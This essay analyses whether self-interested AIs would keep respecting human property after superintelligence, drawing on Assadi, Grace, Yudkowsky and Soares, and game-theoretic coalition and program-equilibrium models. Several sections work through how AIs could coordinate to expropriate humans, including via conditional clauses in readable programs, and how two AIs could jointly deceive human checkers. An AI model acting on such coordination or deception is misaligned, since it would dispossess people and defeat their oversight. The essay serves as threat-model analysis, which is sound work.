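In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept, for the sake of argument, that AIs might need a law. They imagine two AIs that agree to negotiate a trade before touching each other's things. They argue that the AIs would gain nothing by adding a clause that gives most of the Earth's resources to humans who can't threaten them. Human law similarly protects animals only where human values and tastes call for it, and nobody respected the dodo's property. They regard human ownership of almost everything as a fiction that all the AIs would much rather drop.

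In the city of mice example, humans obey mice, who govern by running over a board with options written on it. This obedience could in principle be an equilibrium, like the pointless rule that kept AIs destroying their own earnings. The city is unbelievable because the human residents would all gain if they stopped obeying, can discuss this with one another, and can easily tell which claims belong to mice.

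Hanson's retirees ask only to keep their savings and would leave the government to the robots, so they ask for less than the mice have. The residents would be far less tempted to take a small endowment from the mice than to overturn a law that gave the mice most of the city and every important decision. The analogy is therefore a better argument against humans ruling an AI civilisation than against their keeping a modest holding in it. But humans would begin with much more than that, and the AIs would have to reduce the human share without taking all of it.

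Simon Lermen's essay *On owning galaxies* (January 2026) criticises people who expect their shares in AI companies to buy them moons and galaxies. Lermen argues that property always depends on somebody's power, whether the owner's, a state's or another organisation's, and that superintelligence will overturn the present distribution of power. He grants that many unaligned AIs might respect one another's property, as countries follow international law because doing so is often better for them than war. But he argues that humans wouldn't be parties to the agreement. He expects AIs to have a system of property different from human contracts, just as contracts differ from the way dogs mark trees.

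Another of Lermen's objections would apply even if AIs followed human law to the letter. An advanced AI could get people to sign away everything they own in a legally binding contract. This would not be expropriation, because they consented, but they would be left with nothing. Human law guards against this with rules on fraud, undue influence and mental capacity. AIs might want such rules too, because a newer model could outwit an older one. But they would write them to suit the differences in ability among AIs, and a contract that an older AI could understand might still be far too complex for any human to understand.

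The writer Scott Alexander replied to Lermen that the survival of property is one of many possible scenarios. He thinks AIs may keep following the specifications that companies write for them, including instructions not to break national law, so that the later economy grows out of the present one. This argument depends on training having succeeded, and he concedes that if AI is misaligned, "obviously nobody gets anything". He therefore does not defend the claim that selfish AIs would respect human property.

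Another reader's reply is closer to Hanson's argument. This reader wrote that if the property system carried over continuously and peacefully, a later regime would struggle to decide which property claims to honor, and the main contest would be between order and chaos, with humans and AIs both on the side of order. The agreement between the two AIs simplifies the situation by beginning with two owners and a pile of unclaimed goods. Real AIs would begin with millions of existing titles, contracts and debts that connect them to people and to one another.

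### Whom a law without police has to serve

How easily AIs could leave humans out depends partly on who enforces their law. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem among the citizens. Officials respect limits on their power when it is in their interest, which it usually is if citizens would resist a breach together. But a ruler can rob one group while leaving another alone or buying its support with part of the proceeds.

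The economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui built a laboratory game around this problem. A leader decides whether to take from two responders, who then decide simultaneously whether to challenge the leader. When the responders couldn't communicate, leaders took nothing in 7 per cent of cases. When the responders could send each other non-binding messages about their intentions, the figure rose to between 25 and 37 per cent. Cason and Mui later found, in *Coordinating Resistance Through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2014), that repeating the game was far from enough to deter leaders and that communication between the responders was critical.

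In a repeated game, a responder the leader has spared still has a selfish reason to help the victim, because the responder may be the next target and need the victim's help. AIs could have this reason to defend each other, but not to defend humans who were too weak to affect the outcome of any later challenge, however well they and the AIs could communicate.

*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) shows how a legal order could work without police. In its model, a seller deals with two buyers in every period and sometimes gets a chance to cut costs at one buyer's expense. If each buyer pays 10 and honest delivery costs the seller 6, the seller earns 4 from each buyer and saves 6 by cheating one. Cheating pays if only the victim refuses to buy in the next period, because the seller then loses 4, which counts as 3.6 at a discount factor of 0.9. If both buyers refuse, the seller loses 8,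 which counts as 7.2, and cheating doesn't pay.

The buyer who wasn't cheated needs a reason to join the boycott, because joining means giving up a worthwhile purchase. Buyers in the model also disagree about what counts as cheating, so they rely on a public institution, such as a court or a merchants' guild, to classify what the seller did. A buyer who skips a boycott reveals that it no longer finds the institution's rulings worth enforcing. The seller and the other buyer then expect no more joint boycotts, so the buyer who skipped loses its own protection too. Each buyer therefore joins boycotts on the other's behalf to keep that protection.

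This works only if the rulings protect each buyer often enough to make boycotting worthwhile. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, conclude that such a legal order must avoid systems of privilege, but they add that it has to protect only agents who are essential to enforcement. The 2012 paper illustrates the point with two members of an elite and a peasant. If a boycott by the elite is enough to deter the seller, cheating may count as wrong under the law only when the victim belongs to the elite. If the seller sometimes depends on the peasant's business, so that the peasant has to boycott too, the law must also protect the peasant. Humans whose boycott no AI would notice are like the peasant in the first case, who can be left unprotected.

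The model still gives Hanson's single law some support. The buyers must judge the seller's conduct the same way, and Hadfield and Weingast expect enforcement to break down if the classifications become too ambiguous. They also suspect that rules are more likely to last if they address persons or entities in the abstract instead of specific individuals. A rule against taking what someone else owns is easy to apply. If everyone must first establish whether the owner is a human or an AI, they will often disagree when human and AI property are hard to separate.

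### What it costs to draw the line

Grace thinks the main danger is an obvious boundary between groups. Conspirators normally have to recruit in secret, but AIs that all notice the same boundary can act together without communicating, because each expects the others to stop defending whoever is on the other side.

The figures from the earlier example show how weak that expectation can be. Suppose an AI believes that a share s of the AIs is about to start robbing humans, after which the robbers and the loyal AIs will refuse to deal with each other. Joining the robbers is worth 50 + 90s, as before. Staying loyal is worth 100 − 90s, because a loyal AI loses its trade with everyone who left. Joining is the better choice once s passes about 28 per cent, although the robbers are worse off than under the old norm until s reaches about 56 per cent. An AI may therefore join the robbers to avoid losing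 its trading partners, even if it would have preferred that nobody start robbing.

A clear boundary between humans and AIs would also make AIs that rob humans less afraid of being robbed next. If no division among the AIs is as clear, each can treat the robbery as a special case that won't be repeated. Grace concludes that humans would be safer among a wide variety of robots and human–robot hybrids, with trade and friendships that make it hard to guess who would side with whom. She thinks it would be terrible to put humans and AIs under different laws from the start, as if they were foreign nations.

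Mixed ownership would make human property hard to separate from AI property. A company might have human and AI shareholders, owe money to a bank run by AIs, and hold patents in trust for a person's children. To take the human share, AIs would have to decide who controls the company, whether the bank can still collect its debt and what becomes of the trust. Some AI would lose by each decision and have a reason to resist it. But the robbers could compensate these AIs out of what they took, and they would have to untangle ownership only once, while the land and power stations would go on yielding a return. Mixing makes expropriation slower and more contentious, but prevents it only if the AIs with something to lose are numerous enough to keep the others below the 28 per cent.

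Human law currently distinguishes sharply between people and AIs, since people can own property and AIs can't. Many people would like to keep it that way. When Hanson asked his students what kind of robots they wanted, most favoured weak ones of low status. He then asked what should happen if he chose to become a robot himself, and they said he should lose all human privileges. If Grace is right, the boundary between humans and AIs is the one humans most need to blur, and such a law would make it clear to every AI.

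Guive Assadi recommends property rights for AIs partly for this reason. He argues that AIs without rights would have an obvious common cause, and notes that slave revolts have led to indiscriminate massacres of free people. He also considers three arrangements that AIs might settle on instead of the existing property system.

In one of them, a single superintelligent entity has all the property rights. That would require one AI to pull far ahead of the rest, probably through a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software. Assadi puts the chance of such an explosion at 5 to 10 per cent, because the supply of computer chips would be fixed during it and the AIs would have to generate all their own data. He expects AIs to enter the economy gradually instead, because they are far better than people at some tasks but still worse at others. He accepts, however, that AI property rights would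 protect humans less if progress were faster.

AIs might instead recognize property rights only for agents with superhuman skill at coordination. Assadi responds with the example of Amazon and a man who sells ice cream on the beach. Amazon has far more sophisticated legal and technical machinery, yet the seller's property is safe. But the seller also lives under a government that is stronger than Amazon and answers to voters like him. Among AIs, the only comparable power would be the majority of AIs, so the safety of someone in the seller's position would depend on Grace's commitment holding.

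The remaining arrangement gives property to AIs simply because they are AIs, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Assadi replies that most possible divisions of the world, even natural ones, don't lead to war, and that most wars don't become wars of extermination. He thinks those that did typically involved either an irrational ideology, which doesn't fit the usual picture of a dangerous AI, or a side that used its deterrent forces to keep its threats credible. He also asks why the split should fall between AIs and humans. Coalitions might include both or, once humans were more fully obsolete, pit AIs against other AIs.

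These reasons count for more against AIs killing humans than against AIs robbing them. Many divisions stay peaceful partly because each side could hurt the other, but AIs that ran the banks and land registries could reassign human property without a war. The question about coalitions is a better one, because AIs with conflicting goals would have more important quarrels with one another than with humans, and a faction might defend human owners whose assets it was using. Yet rivals who agree on little else can agree to divide what belongs to a third party, as competing empires did with other people's land, and AIs might find that easier than dividing their own possessions.

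### Thief or farmer?

An AI that robs a human will still suffer for it if other AIs conclude that it would rob them too. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that other AIs would conclude this, just as someone who sees a man take eggs from a hen in the man's own barn doesn't conclude that he is a thief.

The conclusion depends on how many other AIs rob humans. Suppose that one AI in ten would cheat an AI partner. If every AI robs humans, the chance that a robber is a cheat is still 10 per cent. If all the cheats rob humans but only a fifth of the reliable AIs do, that chance rises to about 36 per cent, and a careful AI will look for another partner. The farmer keeps his reputation because honest people take eggs too, so the analogy describes a society in which robbing humans is already normal. Where robbing humans is rare, reliable AIs have a reason not to do it, because they could be mistaken for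 cheats, and their restraint keeps it rare.

Agents may also care about how a partner makes its decisions. Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak published a model of this in 2015. In each round, a player can either cooperate or take a temptation whose size is hidden in an envelope, and it can look inside before choosing. Its partner sees whether it looked and what it did, then decides whether to continue the relationship. Suppose cooperation is worth 3 a round to the player, or 30 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. The temptation is usually 10, but one time in ten it is 60. A player who looks will cooperate when it finds 10 and defect when it finds 60. If a betrayal would hurt the partner badly enough, the partner does best to leave anyone who looks. The player then does best to cooperate without looking, since it gives up an average of 15 to keep a relationship worth 30.

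For the same reason, an AI that respected property without checking whether the owner could retaliate would be a safer partner, since any AI might one day be weak. How it treated humans who couldn't retaliate would then be good evidence of how it would treat a weakened AI, if its restraint didn't depend on what kind of being the owner was. Nothing in the envelope model ensures this. An AI could refuse even to consider robbing other AIs while routinely robbing humans, just as people who would never think of cheating a friend take eggs from hens. If AIs could inspect one another's minds, they would have even less use for evidence from how they treated humans.

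Jillian Jordan and colleagues proposed in 2016 that third-party punishment can signal trustworthiness. In their model, agents who have more to gain from being trustworthy also tend to lose less, on balance, by punishing. A bystander who punishes a wrongdoer therefore shows that it is probably a good partner, and others choose it more often. This could give a selfish AI a reason to punish those who rob humans, even if it didn't care about the victim and nobody would punish it for doing nothing.

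Experiments with people partly support this idea. In *Why we don't always punish* (2019), participants were more willing to play a trust game with someone who had punished on another person's behalf than with someone who had punished as a victim. But when they judged third parties, 82 per cent preferred those who compensated the victim. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* (2022) found that people spent more on both helping and punishing when watched, but the effect was stronger for helping, and observers also showed a stronger preference for helpers than for punishers. *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* (Engeler and Raihani, 2024) found that helping without first checking the cost signalled trustworthiness, in line with the envelope model, but punishing without checking did not.

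*Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* found that cooperation suffered when punishers received money for punishing, although most people asked in advance expected paid punishers to leave receivers better off. This complicates the remedy of confiscating what a robber took from a human. If the punishers keep the goods, other AIs can't tell whether they are defending property or enriching themselves. Returning the goods to the human would be a clearer signal, and closer to the compensation that people in the experiments preferred, but it would improve the punishers' reputation only among AIs that already considered the robbery wrong.

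## Would AIs that took from humans fear being next?

An AI that sees nothing wrong with robbing humans may still oppose it because it fears that AIs that rob humans could later rob other AIs. Grace and Assadi both rely on this fear but emphasise different dangers.

Grace argues that robbing one minority would make the next easier to rob. Before the first robbery, an AI that considers joining in has to guess how many others will take part. After one succeeds, each AI expects more of the others to join next time, so each has more reason to join. An AI that could be in the winning majority the first time must therefore consider the chance of being in the losing minority the second time. Some AIs may be sure that they will always be on the winning side. Grace answers that the organisers still need a majority, and every AI that lacks this confidence has a reason to refuse.

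Assadi gives more weight to lost production. Even if nobody touches an AI's own property, it will find less to buy once others stop working and investing for fear of theft. He discussed his essay with Daniel Filan in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 episode of the AXRP podcast, and gave the example of a restaurant owner who might not bother to clean the floors if someone may take the restaurant tomorrow. The customers then suffer too, although nobody has stolen anything from them. So an AI too strong to be robbed can still have a reason to oppose robbery if it buys from weaker AIs or employs them.

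### Why 49 states leave Alaska alone

Guive Assadi's main example is Alaska, where he estimates that all property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily defeat them in a civil war. He grants that they don't partly because other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the biggest reason is that seizing everything in Alaska would destroy trust in property everywhere else.

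This is plausible because the gain would be small compared with what Americans already own. Seizing Alaska and dividing it among some 340 million other Americans would give each a one-time gain of about $3,000. American households together own more than $150 trillion, so they would lose overall if the seizure reduced the value of their other property by even 1 per cent.

Humans would be in Alaska's position only after AIs had become far richer than humans. If AIs start with little property in a world where humans own nearly everything, they would be more like Alaskans who could seize the other 49 states. A 1 per cent fall in the value of what those Alaskans already owned would hardly deter them.

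Filan raised a different objection. Alaskans own a lot of guns and could do great damage to anyone who tried to conquer them. They are also much like other Americans, so someone in Ohio who saw Alaskans lose everything could easily imagine being next. But humans who produced nothing would not resemble AIs that did all the important work. Assadi replied that weak groups, such as insurgents, often inflict serious damage even when they lose, but he didn't rely on this argument. That kind of protection depends on force, and it would disappear if AIs learned to guard what they owned.

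### What war communism can show

Assadi cites Soviet Russia as evidence of what happens when property becomes insecure. Under war communism, from 1918 to 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned farm produce and eliminated private trade. In the interview with Filan, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, urban wages by about two thirds and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, while Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 per cent of their people.

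Economic historians support his account of how bad the collapse was and when it happened. According to Harrison and Markevich (2012), in *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922*, average incomes in 1917 were no more than 20 per cent below their prewar level, a smaller fall than in France or Germany. By 1919, incomes had sunk to a level that Europe had not seen since the Middle Ages. Some 13 million people, nearly one in ten of the prewar population, had died prematurely by the time recovery was under way. Markevich and Harrison (2011) had earlier reconstructed national income in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* and found that the economy did somewhat better before the Civil War, and worse during it, than historians had thought. Most of the collapse therefore came after the Bolsheviks took power.

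It is harder to say how much of the poor economic performance the expropriations caused, because the policy and the Civil War cover the same years. Harrison and Markevich's 2010 summary of this research, *Russia's Real National Income*, described it as the performance of war communism, and the 2011 paper described it as that of the Civil War. Trade between farms and cities had also begun to fail under the tsar. Harrison and Markevich find that farmers' food sales fell by much more than the fall in production could explain. War production had displaced the tools and consumer goods farmers wanted, and inflation had made the rest expensive. This supports Assadi's claim that people stop supplying others when there is little to buy in return, but part of the breakdown began before the Bolsheviks had confiscated anything.

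The comparison has a more serious problem. The Bolsheviks took grain from the peasants who grew it, which gave the peasants an immediate reason to grow less. If AIs seized land and shares from humans who did no work, they would take nothing from the AIs that did the work, so those AIs would produce less only if they expected the seizures to spread to them.

The Soviet default on foreign debt is a closer parallel. Russia borrowed $4.5 billion during the war, nearly all of it from Britain and France, and in 1918 the Soviet government refused to repay it. The lenders were foreigners who did no work in the Russian economy, much like humans living on the returns from their property. Harrison and Markevich call this perhaps the largest default up to that time, and the longest in history, since the Soviet Union returned to the international bond market only in 1987, with a token repayment. Robbing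 outsiders therefore had consequences, but the Soviet state withstood them and still became a nuclear-armed superpower. Those consequences also depended on other foreign lenders, who saw that they could be treated the same way and could withhold money the Soviet Union might have wanted. If AIs robbed all humans, any such boycott would have to come from other AIs.

### The A, B and C AIs

Assadi's argument depends on some AIs seeing themselves in the humans' position. In the interview with Filan, he imagines a society in which humans are the least capable group, followed in increasing order of capability by A AIs, B AIs and C AIs. All three kinds of AI do useful work. If the AIs rob the humans, the A AIs become the weakest property owners, and Assadi expects them to foresee this and object.

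Filan's biggest criticism is that AIs could take only from those who do no useful work. The A AIs do some of the work, so the others gain from keeping them, however much better the C AIs are. Humans do none, so the AIs can take from them without threatening anyone who works. Assadi replies that the A AIs will probably become useless one day too, but will still have the property they have accumulated. They will then be in the same position as the humans were. He compares the proposed rule to "He who does not work, neither shall he eat", which is bad for anyone who plans to retire.

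This reply requires AI progress to continue after humans become obsolete and to produce new AIs that differ from the old ones. Filan finds that plausible, although he can imagine a distant point at which nobody can get more out of each atom. Assadi thinks the economy could keep changing even then. Better ways of managing companies can raise output without new physics, and changes in fashion can make a worker obsolete without any progress at all, since the AIs that are best at making one fashionable bracelet may not be best at making the next.

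If AIs could stay useful by upgrading themselves, they would have less to fear. Assadi asks why humans couldn't upgrade themselves too, perhaps as digital copies of their brains. Filan answers that developers can design AIs to be easy to upgrade and can keep records of how they trained them, whereas human brains didn't evolve to be easy to upgrade. If he is right, the A AIs could stay useful in a way that humans couldn't, and would be less likely to treat the humans' fate as a warning.

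How soon an AI expects to become obsolete also matters. In the earlier example, each AI gets 10 a period from cooperating with other AIs and can get 4 more by taking from humans, with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose that robbing humans establishes a rule that the useless lose everything. An AI that joins the robbery gets 14 a period while it is useful and nothing afterwards. If the AIs leave humans alone, it gets 10 a period permanently, because it can live on its savings once its work is worthless. Robbery then leaves an AI worse off if it expects to be useful for 11 periods or fewer, and better off if it expects 12 or more. Developers now replace their best models within months, which favours Assadi's argument if later AIs become obsolete as quickly.

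But an obsolete AI may not need property. An AI that wants paperclips could spend all its savings on them while it was still working, or leave its savings to a newer AI that wanted the same thing. It would then lose nothing if other AIs robbed obsolete ones. Nor would a lineage of AIs in which each generation shared its predecessors' goals and inherited their property. Fear of obsolescence restrains only those AIs that want to keep something after they stop producing and have no successor they would trust with it.

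Assadi also gives a historical example of persecution that spread to more people. Martin Niemöller, a Lutheran pastor who at first supported Hitler, did not object to discrimination against Jews. He became a dissident when the regime began to target Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, some of them in his own congregation. Niemöller had misjudged where the persecution would stop, and AIs could make the same mistake about a rule that targets the useless. However, the Nazis widened their definition for ideological reasons. AIs that robbed only for gain would rob others only if they gained from it, and that might never happen.

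### Would the weaker AIs stop working?

Some AIs might be so capable that they would not expect to be next. Filan asks about a case in which the best AIs make up 60 per cent of the workforce, weaker AIs the other 40 per cent, and humans do nothing. Assadi thinks that if the best AIs robbed the humans, the weaker ones might strike or refuse to work for the same wages. The best AIs could survive this, but they might lose more than the humans' property was worth.

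The weaker AIs are more likely to demand higher wages than to strike. A strike requires them to act together, and each would rather leave the striking to the others. But an AI that thinks it may lose its savings has less reason to earn them, so it will want more pay for its work whatever the others do.

Filan replies that the best AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. If the rest of the United States conquered Alaska, it would gain land, but nobody could fill that land with copies of themselves, so conquest would tempt AIs more than it tempts people. Assadi points out that computers are much easier to break than land. Weaker AIs that expected an attack could destroy the data centre they ran on, leaving nothing to steal. Filan suspects that owners would protect computers better as they became more valuable. Assadi notes that people spend less effort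 securing each computer now than they did when computers filled locked rooms. They agree that the question is open.

Assadi also argues that small models may always be the cheapest way to do simple, repetitive work. If so, an economy that killed its small models would have to replace them.

These replies make it less likely that the best AIs would rob the weaker ones, but they also weaken the threat of a strike. If the weaker AIs can make themselves unprofitable to rob, or if the best AIs will always need them, they have little reason to think they are next when somebody robs the humans. They would demand higher wages only if they were vulnerable enough to be afraid, and the demand would matter only if they were hard to replace. Humans would be relying on a group of AIs that met both conditions, even though being hard to replace gives an AI less reason to be afraid.

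### How large the risk would have to be

To work out how much fear would be enough to deter the AIs from robbing humans, we can keep the earlier figures of v = 10 for cooperation, g = 4 for taking from humans and d = 0.9. Suppose that if the AIs rob humans, there is a chance q in each later period that they turn on one another and lose everything, including what they took.

Leaving humans alone is worth v/(1 − d), or 100. Robbing them is worth (v + g)/(1 − d(1 − q)), because each later payoff arrives only if the collapse hasn't happened yet. Comparing the two, restraint is at least as good when

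q ≥ (1 − d)g/(d·v),

which comes to about 4.4 per cent. At that rate, there would be a 37 per cent chance of collapse within ten periods. The threshold changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Smallest q at which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| As above | 4.4% |
| AIs keep the 4 a period from human property after a collapse | 7.4% |
| More patient AIs (d = 0.99) | 0.4% |
| Less patient AIs (d = 0.5) | 40% |
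| Human property worth 0.04 a period | 0.04% |
| Human property worth 20 a period | 22% |

Patient AIs that are already much richer than humans would need very little fear to leave them alone.

The formula also assumes that the risk never fades. If the AIs would be in danger only in the period after the robbery, and could then trade as before, the chance of collapse in that period would have to be about 32 per cent. The robbers would have strong reason to end the danger quickly, for instance by announcing strict new protections for AI property. Lenin's retreat from war communism is a rough precedent, since his government abolished private trade and then allowed it again within a few years. But Harrison and Markevich find that the losses of the Civil War persisted into the recovery, so a change of policy may not restore output at once.

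Assadi and Filan disagree, in effect, about the size of q. Nobody has measured it for AIs, and the historical cases don't provide an estimate. The other states have never tried to seize Alaska, and under war communism the government robbed the producers from the start, so the robbery could not have spread to them later. The more clearly AIs saw humans as a special case, the lower q would be.

Even a high q might not restrain any particular AI. Suppose there are 100 AIs, and each one that robs humans adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of collapse in every period. If all of them rob, the chance is 10 per cent and each AI's prospects are worth about 74, compared with 100 if none do. But if only one robs, it gets about 139, because it adds so little to the danger. If the other 99 rob, an AI that refrains gets only about 53. Each AI does better by robbing whatever the others do, so without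 punishment they all rob and end up worse off than if none had. The fear of being next gives AIs a shared reason to forbid robbing humans, but they would still have to enforce the ban against one another.

### Working out who is next

A model of political power can be used to work out who the next victim would be, which so far has been guesswork. In the working paper *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), which led to a 2008 journal article, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin imagine a society in which each agent has a fixed amount of power, such as a number of guns. A group's power is the sum of its members' power. The ruling coalition divides a fixed resource among its members, for example in proportion to their power, and outsiders get none of it. Each member therefore wants the ruling coalition to have as little total power as possible while still including them.

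A coalition must meet two conditions to rule. It must have enough power to defeat everyone else, which under majority rule means more than half the total. It must also be self-enforcing, meaning that no smaller group inside it is both strong enough to expel the rest and itself self-enforcing. If several coalitions meet both conditions, the one with the least total power wins, because agents that belong to more than one of them get a larger share there.

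One can apply this definition, which seems circular, by starting with the smallest groups. An agent on its own is always self-enforcing. Two agents with unequal power never are, because the stronger one has more than half the power and will expel the weaker. Three agents are self-enforcing if none is stronger than the other two combined and no two have equal power. Any two of them could expel the third, but the weaker of those two would then be expelled by the stronger, so it refuses. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that a coalition is stable because the smaller groups that could overthrow it are unstable.

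The weakest agent isn't always the next victim. In one of their examples, agents with powers of 3, 4 and 5 face a fourth with a power of 10. The three expel the fourth, because any of them that sided with it would soon be at its mercy. But when the powers are 2, 4, 7 and 10, the three strongest expel the weakest.

Now suppose that three AIs have powers of 30, 40 and 50, and humans have a combined power of 1. The total is 121, so a coalition needs more than 60.5 to rule. The three AIs have 120, and none is stronger than the other two combined, so they are self-enforcing without humans. No smaller coalition is both strong enough and self-enforcing, so the three AIs expel the humans and stop there. The AI with 30 is now the weakest, but it isn't next. If the other two expelled it, the AI with 50 would then expel the AI with 40, so the AI with 40 won't agree. Each of these three AIs can watch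 the others rob humans and correctly conclude that it is safe, which is the opposite of what Assadi expects of his A AIs.

The result is different with two AIs that have powers of 50 and 49, and humans with a power of 2. The total is 101, so a coalition needs more than 50.5 to expel anyone. The two AIs could expel the humans together, but the AI with 50 would then have more than half of the remaining 99 and could take everything. The AI with 49 therefore refuses. The humans won't join either AI against the other, because the remaining AI would then expel them. All three stay, and the humans get a share of the resource.

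Humans keep this position only while their power is above 1. If it falls below 1, the stronger AI alone has more than half of the total and expels the humans and the other AI. The AI with 49 would therefore have a selfish reason to help humans keep their weapons, while the AI with 50 would have a reason to take them away.

Whether humans are kept can also depend on small differences in power among the AIs. If three AIs have powers of 40, 40.5 and 42 and humans have 1, the same method gives a ruling coalition of humans and the two weaker AIs. This coalition has a majority, and neither of its AIs is strong enough to expel the other two members, so the strongest AI is removed. In all of these cases, fear protects humans only where removing them would upset the balance among the AIs. AIs with powers of 30, 40 and 50 can balance one another without humans, so removing the humans threatens none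 of them.

Acemoglu and colleagues treat a group that has solved its internal cooperation problems as a single individual. If Filan's best AIs acted together and had 60 per cent of the power as well as 60 per cent of the jobs, they would count as one agent with a majority, and no balance of power would restrain them.

Even when humans stay in the coalition, they may not keep their property. If the members divide the resource in proportion to power, humans with a power of 2 out of 101 get about 2 per cent of it, however much they owned before. In a very rich economy that would probably be enough to live on, but they would have lost most of what they owned.

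### What the model leaves out

Real societies are often more stable than the model predicts. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when members have nearly equal power under majority rule, a coalition is self-enforcing only if its size is one less than a power of two, such as 3, 7, 15 or 31. A union of fifty nearly equal states would therefore shrink to 31, which would divide up the property of the other 19. The United States doesn't fit the model exactly, because its states differ in power and its constitution requires much more than a simple majority, but such a purge still seems extremely unlikely. Something the model omits must be holding such unions together.

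Production is one likely candidate. The model divides a fixed resource, so expelling someone never shrinks the total, whereas Assadi argues that it would. In the case with powers of 30, 40 and 50, expelling the humans raises each AI's share by less than 1 per cent. If fear of further expulsions reduced output by 1 per cent, all three AIs would be better off leaving the humans in place. Fighting also causes almost no losses in the model, and small losses would have the same effect. These omissions make humans look less safe than they might be.

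The model also omits binding commitments to a later division of the resource, which makes the humans look safer. They were safe only because the weaker AI, with 49, couldn't trust the stronger one, with 50. If the two AIs could make a binding promise not to turn on each other, they could expel the humans and share everything.

Power is also fixed in the model, so none of the agents ever becomes obsolete. Suppose instead that the strongest of the earlier AIs with powers of 30, 40 and 50 is about to grow to some level between 50 and 90, with every level equally likely. Below 70, the other two can hold it back without the humans' help. Above 71, it has more power than the other AIs and humans combined. There is a 1 in 40 chance that it lands between 70 and 71, where only the humans' added power of 1 stops it from taking everything.

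In that narrow range, the AI with 30 would keep about 21 per cent of the resource instead of losing it all. On average, keeping the humans is therefore worth about 0.5 per cent of the resource to it after the change, while expelling them would raise its share by only about 0.2 per cent. If the change is coming soon, the AI does better to wait, and so does the AI with 40. The strongest AI can't expel the humans alone, so the humans stay for now. This would still be true if the humans were weaker, because the gain from expelling them and their value as a possible ally shrink together. But once the change is over and the AIs know how strong each of them is, the two weaker AIs no longer have this reason to keep the humans. Humans would be safe for as long as the AIs expected further shifts in power that might leave the AIs nearly balanced.

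In later work, the same economists show that expecting change can also make rulers harsher. *Political Economy in a Changing World* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2015) studies societies in which radical groups may seize power by chance. It identifies conditions under which the presence of radicals leads to the repression of less radical groups, and finds that repression by one group can encourage repression by another. An AI that feared a hostile rival might likewise move against humans who were no threat, because their support could help the rival win. The AI with 50 has this motive when humans hold the balance between it and the AI with 49.

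Rulers who fear losing power accept lower output. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) surveys research on how dictators try to survive coups and revolutions. It explains why they give loyalists jobs that require competence, and why they restrict the media even though this makes their bureaucracies work less well. Assadi's argument assumes that AIs won't rob humans because doing so would damage the economy. An AI that expected humans to help a rival take everything from it might decide that the damage was worth it.

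## Could AIs coordinate so well that they need no rules humans share?

AIs that could make binding promises could expel humans without fearing that they would then turn on one another. They might also have little use for property. Property rights settle questions such as who may sleep in which house. Agents that could settle every such question among themselves, and be sure that everyone would comply, wouldn't need property rights. Guive Assadi accepts that AIs without coordination problems would have no reason to preserve these rights, because the rights exist to solve those problems.

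### Ways to make a promise binding

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest several ways AIs might coordinate without rules that humans share. An AI might inspect another's mind to see whether it intends to steal. If minds are too hard to read, AIs might redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy. Two AIs might oversee the construction of a third that both trust to represent their joint interests. Or they might build a single successor that pursues a combination of their goals.

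Suppose two AIs could fight a war that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning and the second a 40 per cent chance, and that would destroy a quarter of what they were fighting over. On average, fighting would get the first AI 45 per cent of the total and the second 30 per cent. Both would do better if they replaced themselves with a single successor that spends 60 per cent of everything on the first AI's goal and 40 per cent on the second's. There would then be only one agent, so there would be nobody whose property it needed to respect. Humans would get a share only if one of the original goals included them, or if they were strong enough to demand a share while the successor was being built.

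Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humans could take part in such deals, because humans would lack the skill to design a trustworthy mind to propose, or to tell an honest proposal from a swindle. Humans could ask one AI to check another's design, but two AIs that could read each other's designs could also agree to deceive the humans.

### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied an ideal form of mutual inspection, in which each player can see exactly how the other will decide. In Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 model, each player submits a program to choose its move, and each program receives the other's source code before acting. The programs form a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching to a different program while the other player's program stays the same.

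Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma only once, so that both would ordinarily cheat and get 1. Now suppose each submits a program to play for them, "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise cheat". The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If A switches to a program that always cheats, the texts no longer match, so B's program cheats too and A gets 1. A therefore does better by keeping the original program, even though B could not punish A in a later round.

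Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for such programs, restated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024). Programs that meet only once can sustain the same range of payoffs as patient players in a repeated game. As with repeated games, this doesn't settle how AIs would treat humans. AIs could submit programs that cooperate only with programs that spare humans, or only with programs that rob humans.

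But readable programs would make it easier to switch from one pattern to the other. Among the 101 AIs of the earlier example, a conspirator had to recruit 56 others in secret and risked exposure each time. With readable programs, each AI could add a clause that makes it rob humans if at least 57 programs contain the same clause, and otherwise leave them alone. An AI would lose nothing by adding the clause if too few others did. To prevent this, the other AIs' programs would have to punish any AI merely for having the clause, and selfish AIs would need a reason to do this rather than adopt the clause themselves.

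Humans can't submit their minds as programs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that if a player can change its behaviour without changing anything the other player sees, the other can't make its response depend on the change. The first player therefore takes whichever move is best for it. In a single prisoner's dilemma, that move is to cheat, and the other player's best reply is to cheat as well. In such a game, an AI would have no reason to cooperate with a human it couldn't read. Even if it could read the human perfectly, it would still cheat if the human couldn't read it, because it could change its behaviour undetected.

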